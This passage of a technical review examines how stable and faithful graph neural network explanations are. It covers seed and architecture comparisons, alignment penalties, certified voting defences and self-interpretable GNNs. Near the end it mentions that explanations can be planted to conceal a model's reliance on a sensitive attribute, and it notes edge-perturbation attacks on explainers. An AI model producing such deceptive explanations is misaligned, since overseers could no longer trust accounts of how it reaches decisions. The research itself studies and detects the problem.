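The control would take little extra work, because Kosan's team already trained every architecture ten times to measure its accuracy. Ten GCNs form 45 pairs with the same architecture, and pairing each GCN with each of ten GATs gives 100 mixed pairs. With one explainer seed for each network, both groups would contain the same amount of explainer noise, and only the mixed pairs would differ in the aggregation rule.

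*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, already uses this design. It compares explanations across four separately trained copies of each network variant, which gives six pairs per variant. It also tests its explanations by perturbing the node with the highest score and checking whether the network's decision changes, then repeats the test on networks with random weights. With graph-based encoders, decisions changed 3.5 to 4.2 times as often in trained networks as in random ones.

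It would also be useful to add an untrained network with random weights to the GNN comparison. If GNNExplainer's edges for a trained GCN had an overlap of 0.43 with those for an untrained GCN, an overlap of 0.43 with those for a GAT would not be evidence of what the GAT had learned.

### Counterfactual explainers and evidence of a changed model

The counterfactual tests give more direct evidence about the networks, because a flipped label is a change in the GNN's own prediction. The table gives RCExplainer's sufficiency on each dataset's test graphs. For a counterfactual explainer, this is the share of graphs whose label stays the same, so lower is better. The last column gives the overlap between the edited graphs for the GCN and those for each of the other networks, again the GAT, the GIN and GraphSAGE. A dash means there were no graphs to compare.

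| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE | Overlap with the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.95 |
| Proteins | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.88, –, 0.88 |
| Mutag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.94, –, 0.90 |
| IMDB-B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 |
| AIDS | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89, –, – |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |

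On the AIDS dataset, RCExplainer changed the label of 90% of the molecules by deleting a single bond when the network was a GAT, compared with 9% for the GCN and 7% for the GIN. The GAT and the GCN are almost equally accurate on this dataset, at 0.997 and 0.999, so networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their sensitivity to deleted bonds.

The two percentages aren't equally strong evidence. When RCExplainer flips a label by deleting a bond, it proves that the GNN's output depends on that bond. When it fails, it may have missed a bond that would have flipped the label. So the GAT is certainly fragile, but the GCN may be less robust than it looks. A flip also doesn't show that the bond is chemically meaningful, because deleting almost any other bond might flip the GAT's label too. Deleting random bonds would test this.

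The factual overlaps barely reflect the GAT's unusual behaviour. On AIDS, its explanations overlap with the GCN's at 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the GIN's. The large difference between networks doesn't show up in the ten-edge overlap, presumably because ten edges cover most of a small molecule.

The high overlaps in the last column are weak evidence of agreement, because they measure the similarity of whole edited graphs, not of the deleted edges. Some may also be based on very few graphs. On Proteins, the overlap of 0.88 has a reported standard deviation of zero, which would fit a comparison based on a single protein. If two explanations each delete a different edge from a protein with 17 edges, the overlap is 15/17, or 0.88.

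On Mutag, where molecules average about 20 bonds, CF² deleted two bonds on average to change the GCN's label but about 20 to change the GIN's. RCExplainer found no counterfactual for the GIN. The GIN may rely mainly on which atoms are present, so that its label changes only when nearly all the bonds are gone. If so, no small set of bonds would be a good explanation.

On IMDB-B, CLEAR's overlaps are higher between architectures (0.60 to 0.76) than between restarts on the GCN (0.27 to 0.28). This doesn't show that CLEAR is more stable across architectures than across seeds, because the two experiments appear to have used different settings. With the GCN, CLEAR made an average of 424 edits per graph in the architecture test but only 181 to 219 in the seed test.

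### Feature importance in retrained networks

Two studies published in 2026 vary both the model seed and the architecture. They measure the importance of node features instead of edges, so their figures can't fill the gap in GNNX-Bench, but they show how much retraining can affect explanations.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov chose a task with a known theory, in which GNNs distinguish random graphs of two kinds, each graph with 300 nodes. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, links join random pairs of nodes. A Barabási–Albert graph grows node by node, and new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, so a few nodes end up with very many links. Each node has four features: its number of neighbours (degree), the average degree of those neighbours, how densely those neighbours link to each other (clustering), and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs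 to a subgraph whose nodes all have at least $k$ neighbours within it.

The researchers trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers, and all reached 100% accuracy. They averaged GNNExplainer's feature scores over the nodes of each graph. The scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the model seed. Only the low importance of clustering stayed fairly constant. When they applied the same method to randomised versions of four real networks, including US airports and the internet, accuracy was again 100% and the scores varied even more. For the airport network, the GIN's scores for clustering were almost zero, while the GCN's and the GAT's were higher on the graphs that preserve the most structure.

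They suggest that the seed may matter because retraining produces a network that uses different features, because GNNExplainer finds a different solution, or both. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same trained network would have separated the two explanations. GNNX-Bench includes this restart but does not retrain the GCN.

They also criticise the scores because degree should matter most in theory and often didn't. That criticism is less convincing. If each new node in the Barabási–Albert graphs adds three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, most nodes have a core number of 4, and about 6% have fewer than three neighbours. Core number alone can therefore distinguish the classes. A network that uses it instead of degree is just as accurate, and GNNExplainer would be correct to score core number higher.

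*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the model seed. It explains a whole class of nodes at once. The method picks ten varied nodes from the class and scores each node's features with integrated gradients, which add up how the output responds as the features rise from zero to their actual values. It then averages the scores and keeps the 20 highest-ranking features. None of these steps is random, and in a check on three datasets the method returned the same features each time for a fixed network, so differences between seeds must come from training. But the seeds also change how the data is split, so the networks learn from different nodes as well as from different starting weights.

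They trained 260 networks, one for each combination of 13 datasets, four architectures and five seeds. The table shows the Jaccard overlap of the top 20 features between seeds for six of the datasets. The last column instead shows the number of features that at least three of the four architectures select, divided by 20.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN | Mean | Shared by three architectures |
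|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| CiteSeer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| PubMed | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Photo | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Squirrel | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Texas | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The median of all 52 scores is 0.20, which corresponds to about seven shared features out of 20. So even with a deterministic explainer and an unchanged architecture, retraining can replace most of an explanation. This makes the missing control in GNNX-Bench more important. We can't infer the size of the effect for edges from this result, because a text dataset with thousands of words has many that are near-substitutes for each other, while a molecule has only a few dozen bonds.

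Sahoo and Mishra call the 0.43 for Cora and the 0.37 for Squirrel cross-architecture means, but these figures average the seed scores of the four architectures and don't compare one architecture with another. The last column does compare them, and its result for Squirrel is much worse, with almost no features shared between architectures. Because the two measures have different scales, they don't show that changing the architecture matters more than changing the seed. The Jaccard overlap between architectures would allow that comparison, and the networks needed to compute it are already trained.

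Some of the highest overlap scores are suspect. The GIN on Squirrel has an overlap of 1.00, but its accuracy with only the top 20 features is 0.20, the same as guessing among five classes. Removing those features has no noticeable effect either. If the network barely uses its features, the features' scores may all be close to zero, and the method may return the same features each time only because of how it breaks ties. The GIN on Photo, with an overlap of 0.95, shows a similar pattern.

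The overlap of 0.90 for the GCN on Cora is also doubtful. In a separate test with ten features, the accuracy of these GCNs was 0.680 with a standard deviation of 0.000 over five seeds. Five networks trained on different splits of the data are unlikely to agree so exactly, so some of the runs may have used nearly the same network. Another table in the paper gives the overlap for the same setting as 1.00.

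### Consistency as equal accuracy

All these comparisons test whether explanations are the same. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) instead tests whether they are equally accurate. It calls an explanation method consistent if its accuracy varies little across well-performing models.

The correct explanations for the tasks are known. For example, a GNN has to recognise whether a molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and a correct explanation highlights the atoms of those groups. The training data contain equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither. A network that detects only one group will therefore often be wrong, so accurate networks are more likely to use the intended atoms.

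For each combination of task, architecture and explanation method, they tried 195 model configurations and kept the best 10%, all with predictive performance above 95%. They measured the mean and variance of explanation accuracy. Integrated gradients and class activation maps (CAM) were the most accurate methods, and their accuracy varied least. CAM multiplies a network's last-layer values by its output weights. Explanations of GCNs were the most accurate on average. Explanation accuracy varied a lot for Graph Nets, an architecture with an extra vector for the whole graph, perhaps because that vector mixes information from different nodes.

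This notion of consistency works better when there are several right answers. If a molecule contains the same group twice, an explanation may highlight either copy or both, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues score it against whichever answer it fits best. A method that picks the left group for a GCN and the right one for a GAT is then perfectly consistent, although the Jaccard overlap between the two explanations is 0. But the measure doesn't reveal when two equally accurate explanations make entirely different mistakes. It also works only where the right answers are known.

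High predictive performance doesn't guarantee good explanations even within one architecture. The same study found that explanation accuracy declined late in training, although the networks weren't overfitting. Two GCNs that differ only in when training stopped could therefore have explanations of different quality. A comparison between architectures should at least use the same rule for stopping training, as GNNX-Bench does.

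Longa, Azzolin and colleagues extended such comparisons to eight architectures, twelve explainers and six datasets in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Earlier benchmarks had only ranked pairs of explainers and GNNs, but Longa's group also investigated why some architectures can be explained better than others. They recommend choosing an explainer to suit the setting. Rezaei and colleagues argue that one should repeat a retraining test like theirs whenever one uses an explainer, because explainers performed so differently across the datasets and networks they tested. A chemist who switches from a GCN to a GIN would therefore need to test the explainer again on the GIN, even if it had explained the GCN well.

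## Methods meant to make explanations more stable

Making explanations more stable also tests why they were unstable. Suppose a change to the explainer alone makes its restarts on the same GNN agree more often. If the new explanations are at least as faithful to the GNN as the old ones, the explainer caused the variation that disappeared. If they are less faithful, the change may only have brought the explainer closer to one that returns the same edges whatever the GNN does. Each method therefore needs to be evaluated for faithfulness as well as stability.

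### Aligning the GNN's internal vectors

Zhao's group add a penalty to the loss of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer for subgraphs that lead the GNN to the right label by a different route:

$$\min_{G'}\ H_C\big(\hat Y, P(\hat Y' \mid G')\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term is the usual one, which is low when the GNN confidently predicts the original label from the subgraph $G'$. The second measures how far the GNN's internal vectors for the subgraph are from those for the whole graph, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method still limits the size of the explanation.

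Measuring the distance between the vectors directly is a crude solution, because a subgraph lacks most of the graph and some dimensions shift for that reason alone. The method instead compares positions relative to fixed landmarks:

1. It runs the GNN on the graphs of the dataset and collects the vectors at each layer.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into about 20 groups, whose centres become the anchors.
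3. For the whole graph and for the candidate subgraph, it computes the distance from the vector to every anchor, which gives the lists $\mathbf{s}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$.
4. The penalty adds up the squared differences between the two lists over all layers $l$ and the relevant nodes $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} \lVert \mathbf{s}_v^l - \hat{\mathbf{s}}_v^l \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose there are two anchors, and a sentence lies at distances 1 and 4 from them. One phrase from the sentence lies at distances 1.2 and 3.9, and another at 3 and 2. The model labels both phrases "positive", so without the penalty GNNExplainer could return either. The penalty is 0.05 for the first phrase and 8 for the second, which favors the first.

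The penalty is the same for two equivalent nitro groups, because the GNN produces the same vectors from either one alone. Alignment is therefore a useful test, since it should remove the variation that comes from spurious subgraphs and leave the variation from interchangeable ones. But the whole graph always has a penalty of zero, so alignment also favours larger explanations, and the size limit has to counteract this.

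Zhao's group also give a theoretical argument for the penalty. They want to maximise the information that the graph, the explanation and the prediction all share, and they expand it as

$$I(G, G', \hat Y) = I(G', \hat Y) + I(G, G') + H(G' \mid G, \hat Y) - H(G')$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. They drop the last two terms because these depend closely on the size of the explanation, and they approximate $I(G,G')$ by alignment. But a GNN's prediction is a function of the graph, so anyone who knows $G$ also knows $\hat Y$. It follows that $H(G' \mid G, \hat Y) = H(G' \mid G)$, and the last three terms add up to exactly zero. What remains is $I(G', \hat Y)$, the objective that the method was meant to improve. The alignment term appears only because the derivation drops the terms that cancel it, so the case for alignment has to rest on the experiments.

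In these, Zhao's group ran each explainer five times and computed the structural Hamming distance between the top-ranked edges of different runs. Their follow-up, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, adds a version that treats the anchors as the centres of a Gaussian mixture, so that distant anchors count for less. Tree-Grid is a synthetic dataset in which small grids are attached to a binary tree and the GNN has to recognise the grid nodes. Mutag is the dataset that GNNX-Bench calls Mutagenicity. Each cell below gives the result without alignment, with anchors and with the Gaussian mixture. The overlaps are calculated from the mean distances and are lower limits on the true means.

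| Dataset and explainer | Distance, top six edges | Jaccard overlap | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer | 4.39 → 2.21 → 2.13 | 0.46 → 0.69 → 0.70 | 86.2 → 92.4 → 92.5 |
| Tree-Grid, PGExplainer | 1.38 → 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.79 → 0.98 → 0.98 | 92.7 → 94.7 → 96.4 |
| Mutag, GNNExplainer | 4.78 → 3.95 → 3.85 | 0.43 → 0.50 → 0.51 | 74.9 → 78.9 → 79.3 |
| Mutag, PGExplainer | 3.42 → 1.86 → 1.15 | 0.56 → 0.73 → 0.83 | 83.7 → 94.5 → 95.9 |

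AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the known answer scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. It rose in every row, so the explainers did not become more stable by returning arbitrary edges more consistently. For PGExplainer, most of the variation between runs disappeared while its explanations became more accurate, which is good evidence that the explainer caused the variation.

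By contrast, GNNExplainer's overlap on molecules rose only from 0.43 to 0.51, so most of the variation remained. The remaining variation could come from interchangeable bonds, or from the random starting mask and a short optimisation of 100 steps. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The overlap of 0.43 without the remedy is close to the 0.47 that Kosan and colleagues found for the same molecules with ten edges and a different GNN.

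The distance also depends on how many top edges are included. With anchors, GNNExplainer's distance on Tree-Grid is 0.99 for the top three edges, 0.53 for the top four and 1.52 for the top five. The dip at four suggests a gap between the scores of the fourth and fifth edges. On Mutag, the follow-up counts each bond twice, so its top six edges may be as few as three bonds.

AUROC measures agreement with a known answer, which is the same as faithfulness only if the GNN uses that answer. Zhao's group therefore also removed edges in order of their scores. On Tree-Grid and a set of sentences, accuracy fell faster when the explainer used alignment, which indicates that the explainer had found edges the GNN needed. They didn't run this test on Mutag.

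Their most direct test of faithfulness uses MixMotif, in which the label is the type of a planted motif but the graph around the motif can also reveal the label. Without alignment, PGExplainer did not detect the bias, and its AUROC on the motif was 0.711 for a GNN trained on clean data and 0.748 for one trained on biased data. With alignment, the AUROC was 0.795 for the clean GNN and 0.266 for the biased one, so the explainer responded to the change of model, as a faithful explainer should.

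The explainer may have responded too strongly. In the biased data, the surrounding graph predicts the motif 80% of the time, but the biased GNN was right on 99.4% of these graphs. On unbiased data, where the surrounding graph doesn't help predict the motif and guessing would be right 33% of the time, the same GNN was still right 76.5% of the time. It must therefore have used the motifs a good deal, yet the explainer's AUROC of 0.266 means that it mostly ranked motif edges below other edges.

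### Decision regions shared by many graphs

RCExplainer also uses the GNN's internal vectors, but it compares them with the boundaries between classes. A GNN for graph classification turns each graph into a vector, and its final layers assign a label to that vector. If these layers are piecewise linear, as most are, flat boundaries separate the classes, and several boundaries can enclose a region. For each class, Bajaj and colleagues select boundaries that enclose as many training graphs of that class and as few others as possible, so a single region covers many graphs.

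Let $B_i(x) = w_i^T x + b_i$, which is positive on one side of boundary $i$ and negative on the other. With $x_G$ for the vector of the whole graph, $x_S$ for that of the explanation and $x_R$ for that of the graph without the explanation, the main part of the training loss is

$$\alpha\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(-B_i(x_G)\,B_i(x_S)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \min_i\, \sigma\big(B_i(x_G)\,B_i(x_R)\big)$$

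where $n$ is the number of boundaries around the region and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The first term is low if the explanation lies on the same side of every boundary as the whole graph. The second is low if removing the explanation pushes the rest across at least one of them.

Choosing each decision boundary for hundreds of graphs should help against noise, because such a boundary is less likely to depend on details near any one graph. An explainer fitted to a single graph can rely on a small kink in the boundary near that graph, and one added edge may then move the graph past the kink. Suppose a molecule's vector lies 2 units inside its region, and an added bond moves it by 0.3. The vector stays inside the region, so the explanation still has to satisfy the same conditions. But it may contain different edges, since several sets of edges may lie on the right side of every boundary.

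Sharing regions can make little difference in GNNX-Bench, because its GNNs end in a single linear layer and choose between two classes. The space of graph vectors therefore contains only one boundary, which all graphs share. If the implementation draws its boundaries in that space, the selection of regions can't explain why RCExplainer did well under noise. RCExplainer's fixed weights are a more likely reason. GNNs with deeper classifiers would be a better test of shared regions.

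Bajaj's group measured both fidelity, which is the drop in the GNN's confidence when the explanation is removed, and stability under random noise. However, *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (ICLR 2025) reports that RCExplainer and another defence without guarantees were ineffective against edits chosen to do damage.

### Guarantees by voting

Li and colleagues, who had earlier shown that changing two edges could replace most of an explanation, developed a defence called XGNNCert. It guarantees a minimum number of unchanged explanation edges for every attack up to a certain size. They call a method certifiably robust if, after any change of at most $M$ edges, the label stays the same and at least $r$ of the $k$ explanation edges remain in the explanation. The attacker may add edges and delete any existing edges except those in the explanation.

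The method makes many altered copies of the graph and lets them vote:

1. A hash function assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. It uses only the numbers of the two nodes, so an attacker can't influence the assignment.
2. Hybrid graph $i$ receives the real edges of group $i$. It also receives every possible edge, real or not, from a fraction $p$ of the other groups.
3. The GNN classifies all $T$ hybrid graphs, and the most common label wins.
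4. The explainer scores the edges of each hybrid graph with the winning label. An edge gets one vote from each of these graphs in which its score is among the highest.
5. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

A real edge can affect only the hybrid graph of its own group, because the other hybrid graphs contain either all possible edges of that group or none. Changing $M$ edges therefore alters at most $M$ hybrid graphs, each of which can change any edge's vote count by at most one, up or down.

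This is enough to derive a guarantee. Let $v$ be the number of votes for the $r$-th strongest edge of the explanation. Let $u$ be the number for the $(k-r+1)$-th strongest competitor, counting edges that the attacker might add. If fewer than $r$ explanation edges returned, at least $k-r+1$ competitors would have to be in the new explanation, and one of them would have to catch up with an edge that had $v$ votes or more. That can't happen as long as

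$$v - u > 2M$$

For example, suppose the explanation has five edges. Its second strongest edge has 20 votes, and the fourth strongest competing edge has seven. With this lead of 13 votes, at least two of the five edges stay in the explanation after any six changes. By the same reasoning, the label stays the same if it leads the next label by more than $2M$ votes.

The hybrid graphs include edges that don't exist in the real graph so that edges can be ranked by votes. If Li's team only divided the real edges among the groups, each edge would appear in one graph and could get only one vote. In the hybrid graphs, each edge appears about $pT$ times. The method often worked best with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

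On SG+House, a dataset with planted "house" patterns, XGNNCert guarantees that the explanation contains at least two of the five correct edges after arbitrary changes to an average of 6.2 edges. Two shared edges out of five give an overlap of 0.25, but this is the minimum over every possible attack, and the overlap after a typical change may be much higher.

Li's team report that the defence does not reduce the GNN's predictive performance, or the accuracy of explanations when there is no attack. This is surprising, because the hybrid graphs contain so little of the real graph. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 444 pairs of atoms and 31 bonds. With $T = 30$ and $p = 0.3$, a hybrid graph contains about 133 edges that do not depend on which atoms are bonded, and on average one edge that comes from a real bond. Each vote therefore depends on the types of the atoms and on about one real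 bond. A larger $T$ allows a guarantee against more edits, but leaves even less of the molecule in each hybrid graph.

The voting system is therefore a different predictor from the original GNN, and its explanation applies to the vote. Li's team evaluate explanations by comparing them with known correct edges, which doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to either predictor. The guarantee also leaves the cause of the original instability unknown, because XGNNCert changes the model and the explainer together.

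The guarantee does not cover changes in node numbering or in the explainer's random seed. The hash function depends on how the nodes are numbered, so renumbering the atoms of an unchanged molecule can change the label and the explanation, which is not true of an ordinary GNN. The counting argument also assumes that an unaltered hybrid graph gets the same explanation both times, so an explainer with a random start must run with a fixed seed.

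### Training the GNN and the explainer together

Kosan and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, which is to train the GNN and its explainer together instead of adding the explainer afterwards. Self-interpretable GNNs already work this way. In the usual design, an encoder computes node vectors from the whole graph, and a small network scores each edge from the vectors at its two ends. The encoder then runs again on the graph with its edges weighted by these scores, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. Training maximises

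$$I(G_s; Y) - \beta R(G_s)$$

where $G_s$ is the weighted graph, $Y$ is the label, $R$ penalises explanations that aren't concise and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty.

Joint training makes the restart test meaningless, because the trained model gives each graph one fixed mask and there is no separate explainer to restart. The randomness now comes from training the whole model, so one has to compare models trained from different seeds. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that such models give inconsistent explanations. They trace this to redundancy, which they attribute to too weak a penalty.

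With a weak penalty, a model loses little by keeping irrelevant edges, and each training run may keep different ones. Researchers usually choose the $\beta$ that gives the best accuracy on held-out graphs, which makes this worse because a few extra edges rarely reduce accuracy. Post-hoc explainers have a similar problem when they must return more bonds than are relevant.

Tai's group proposes Explanation Ensemble, which combines the explanations of several models and treats edges on which the models disagree as unreliable. Using five models increases computation by about 400%. The method is less suited to finding out why a particular model made a mistake, because it may discard the edge on which that model wrongly relied.

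One could also average GNNExplainer's masks over explainer seeds while keeping the GNN fixed. Averaging more runs would make the scores more reproducible, but the top ten edges might still vary. If each run picks ten bonds at random from 16 helpful ones, the average scores of all 16 approach the same value, so the choice of ten remains arbitrary. A user who looks at the average scores, and not only at the top ten, would see that there are 16 candidates.

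### Explaining an explanation again

Another check for self-interpretable GNNs is to feed the model its own explanation, the graph with weighted edges, and see whether it returns the same mask. If the explanation contains the evidence for the prediction, the second mask should mark the same evidence. The inconsistency is the distance $d(M^{(1)}, M^{(2)})$ between the first and second masks, for instance the mean absolute difference between their scores.

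In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026), Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that the masks from the two passes often differ, mainly in the scores of unimportant edges. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026), Tai, Liu and colleagues offered an explanation. An edge's score depends on the vectors at its ends, which depend on messages from the neighbouring edges. In the second pass, the model's parameters are the same but those edges carry lower weights, so the vectors and the score change.

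One proposed explanation for why the scores of important edges change less is that the model gives some edges a signal of their own. This signal comes from the two nodes an edge connects, not from their surroundings. On this account, edges with a positive signal keep high scores, edges with a negative signal keep low scores, and the scores of edges without a signal depend on their surroundings.

Suppose, for example, that the score of a bond is $\sigma(a + w)$, where $a$ is the bond's own signal and $w$ is the total weight of the neighbouring bonds. A bond in a nitro group has $a = 2$, and a bond between two carbon atoms has $a = -2$. For both, $w$ is 4 in the first pass and 2 in the second. The nitro bond's score drops from 0.998 to 0.982, while the carbon bond's score drops from 0.88 to 0.50.

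Both bonds depend on their surroundings to the same degree here. The nitro bond seems stable because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high values. A stable score may therefore show only that the score was extreme, and it doesn't prove that the signal is independent of the surroundings. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three kinds of edges from behaviour and can't identify them in the model's parameters.

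Their experiment on BA-2Motifs is consistent with this idea. They compared the change in each edge's score with the average change among its neighbours, and repeated this with stronger penalties on explanation size. With a weak penalty, the two changes were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the correlation for important edges rose, and at $\beta = 1$ it could exceed that for unimportant edges. Accuracy fell from 95–97% under weak penalties to 81%. Too strong a penalty thus makes even the relevant edges unreliable.

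Some of the changes may also come from unfamiliar input rather than from a flaw in the first explanation. The part that scores edges is trained only on vectors computed from whole graphs, but in the second pass it receives vectors from a graph with reduced weights.

### Training for consistency and correcting afterwards

The first remedy, from *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, is to fine-tune the model with an extra term that rewards agreement between the two masks. The follow-up includes results for this method on four datasets, with ten trained models each and a GIN as the encoder. For an attention-based model on Mutagenicity, they were:

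| Training | Mean edge score | Label changes on the explanation alone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 0.37% | 91.7% |
| With consistency term | 99.99% | 0.00% | 81.8% |
| With consistency term and size penalty | 9.6% | 0.61% | 98.3% |

With the consistency term alone, the model gave nearly every edge a score of 1. Its explanation was then the whole molecule, and explaining the whole molecule again gives the same result. Such a model has perfect consistency and sufficiency, but its explanation is uninformative. The size penalty prevented this and gave much better explanations than the original training. It also turned the attention-based model into SMGNN, another tested model, and the reported results for the two are identical. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to consistency training alone.

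The consistency term worked better where the model already had a suitable penalty. On Mutagenicity, it raised the AUROC of GSAT, which limits how much information the explanation carries about the graph, from 99.0% to 99.4%. The share of labels that changed when the model was given only the explanation fell from 1.1% to 0.2%, although the mean edge score rose slightly, from 44% to 47%. Here the researchers measured faithfulness, but only by whether the explanation preserves the label.

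The second remedy, Self-Denoising, needs no retraining. It runs the model on its own explanation once and lowers the score of each edge in proportion to how much it changed:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\, m^{(1)}\big), \qquad \Delta s = |m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|$$

where $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the scores from the two passes and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, the nitro bond in the example goes from 0.998 to 0.98 and the carbon bond from 0.88 to 0.55.

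The correction can also repair a wrong ranking. Suppose an important edge has a score of 0.80 that changes by 0.05, and an unimportant one has a score of 0.88 that changes by 0.38. The important edge ranks higher once $\eta$ exceeds $0.08 / (0.88 \times 0.38 - 0.80 \times 0.05)$, or about 0.27. But if $\eta$ is too large, the corrected graph differs so much from the original that the prediction may change. Tai and colleagues therefore fine-tune the classifier briefly on the corrected graphs and choose the $\eta$ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data.

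They tested Self-Denoising with a GIN encoder on four kinds of self-interpretable model and four datasets. AUROC rose in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points, with 4% to 6% more computation. Results for faithfulness, again measured by how often the label changes when the model is given only the explanation, were mixed. The share of changed labels fell from 2.1% to 1.1% for SMGNN on the Benzene dataset, but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% for the attention-based model on Mutagenicity. Tai and colleagues argue that this measure favours oversized explanations, since one that contains almost the whole graph will nearly always preserve the label.

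Their tables don't show whether the corrected explanations are more stable, either when the model explains them again or between models trained from different seeds. The gains in AUROC show that unstable edges tend to be wrong on these datasets. Comparing the top edges from differently seeded models before and after the correction would show whether the method also makes explanations more reproducible, and this would be easy because ten trained models exist for each combination. Applying Self-Denoising before Explanation Ensemble gave better results than the ensemble alone, although that comparison covers AUROC and accuracy and leaves out faithfulness.

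### Built-in explanations that don't explain

Joint training was meant to bring explanations closer to what the model does. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations in the faithfulness of several such models and in the ways of measuring it. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) identify a more serious failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the model infers the label.

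The two-step design makes this possible. Suppose the part that scores edges detects the nitro group from the vectors of the whole molecule. It then gives a high score to one carbon–carbon bond if the molecule is mutagenic, and to one carbon–hydrogen bond if it isn't. The classifier only has to learn which type of bond goes with which label, and it can then predict accurately from the selected bond alone. If every training run produced the same pairing of bonds and labels, the explanations would also agree perfectly between models, but none would include the nitro group.

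According to Azzolin et al., someone can plant such explanations on purpose, for instance to hide that a model uses a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise naturally. Tai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that too strong a size penalty can produce them. The penalty is therefore hard to choose, because a weak one leaves surplus edges that vary between training runs, while a strong one can yield small explanations unrelated to the prediction. Azzolin et al. propose a new measure of faithfulness that they say reliably detects such explanations, whether planted or natural.
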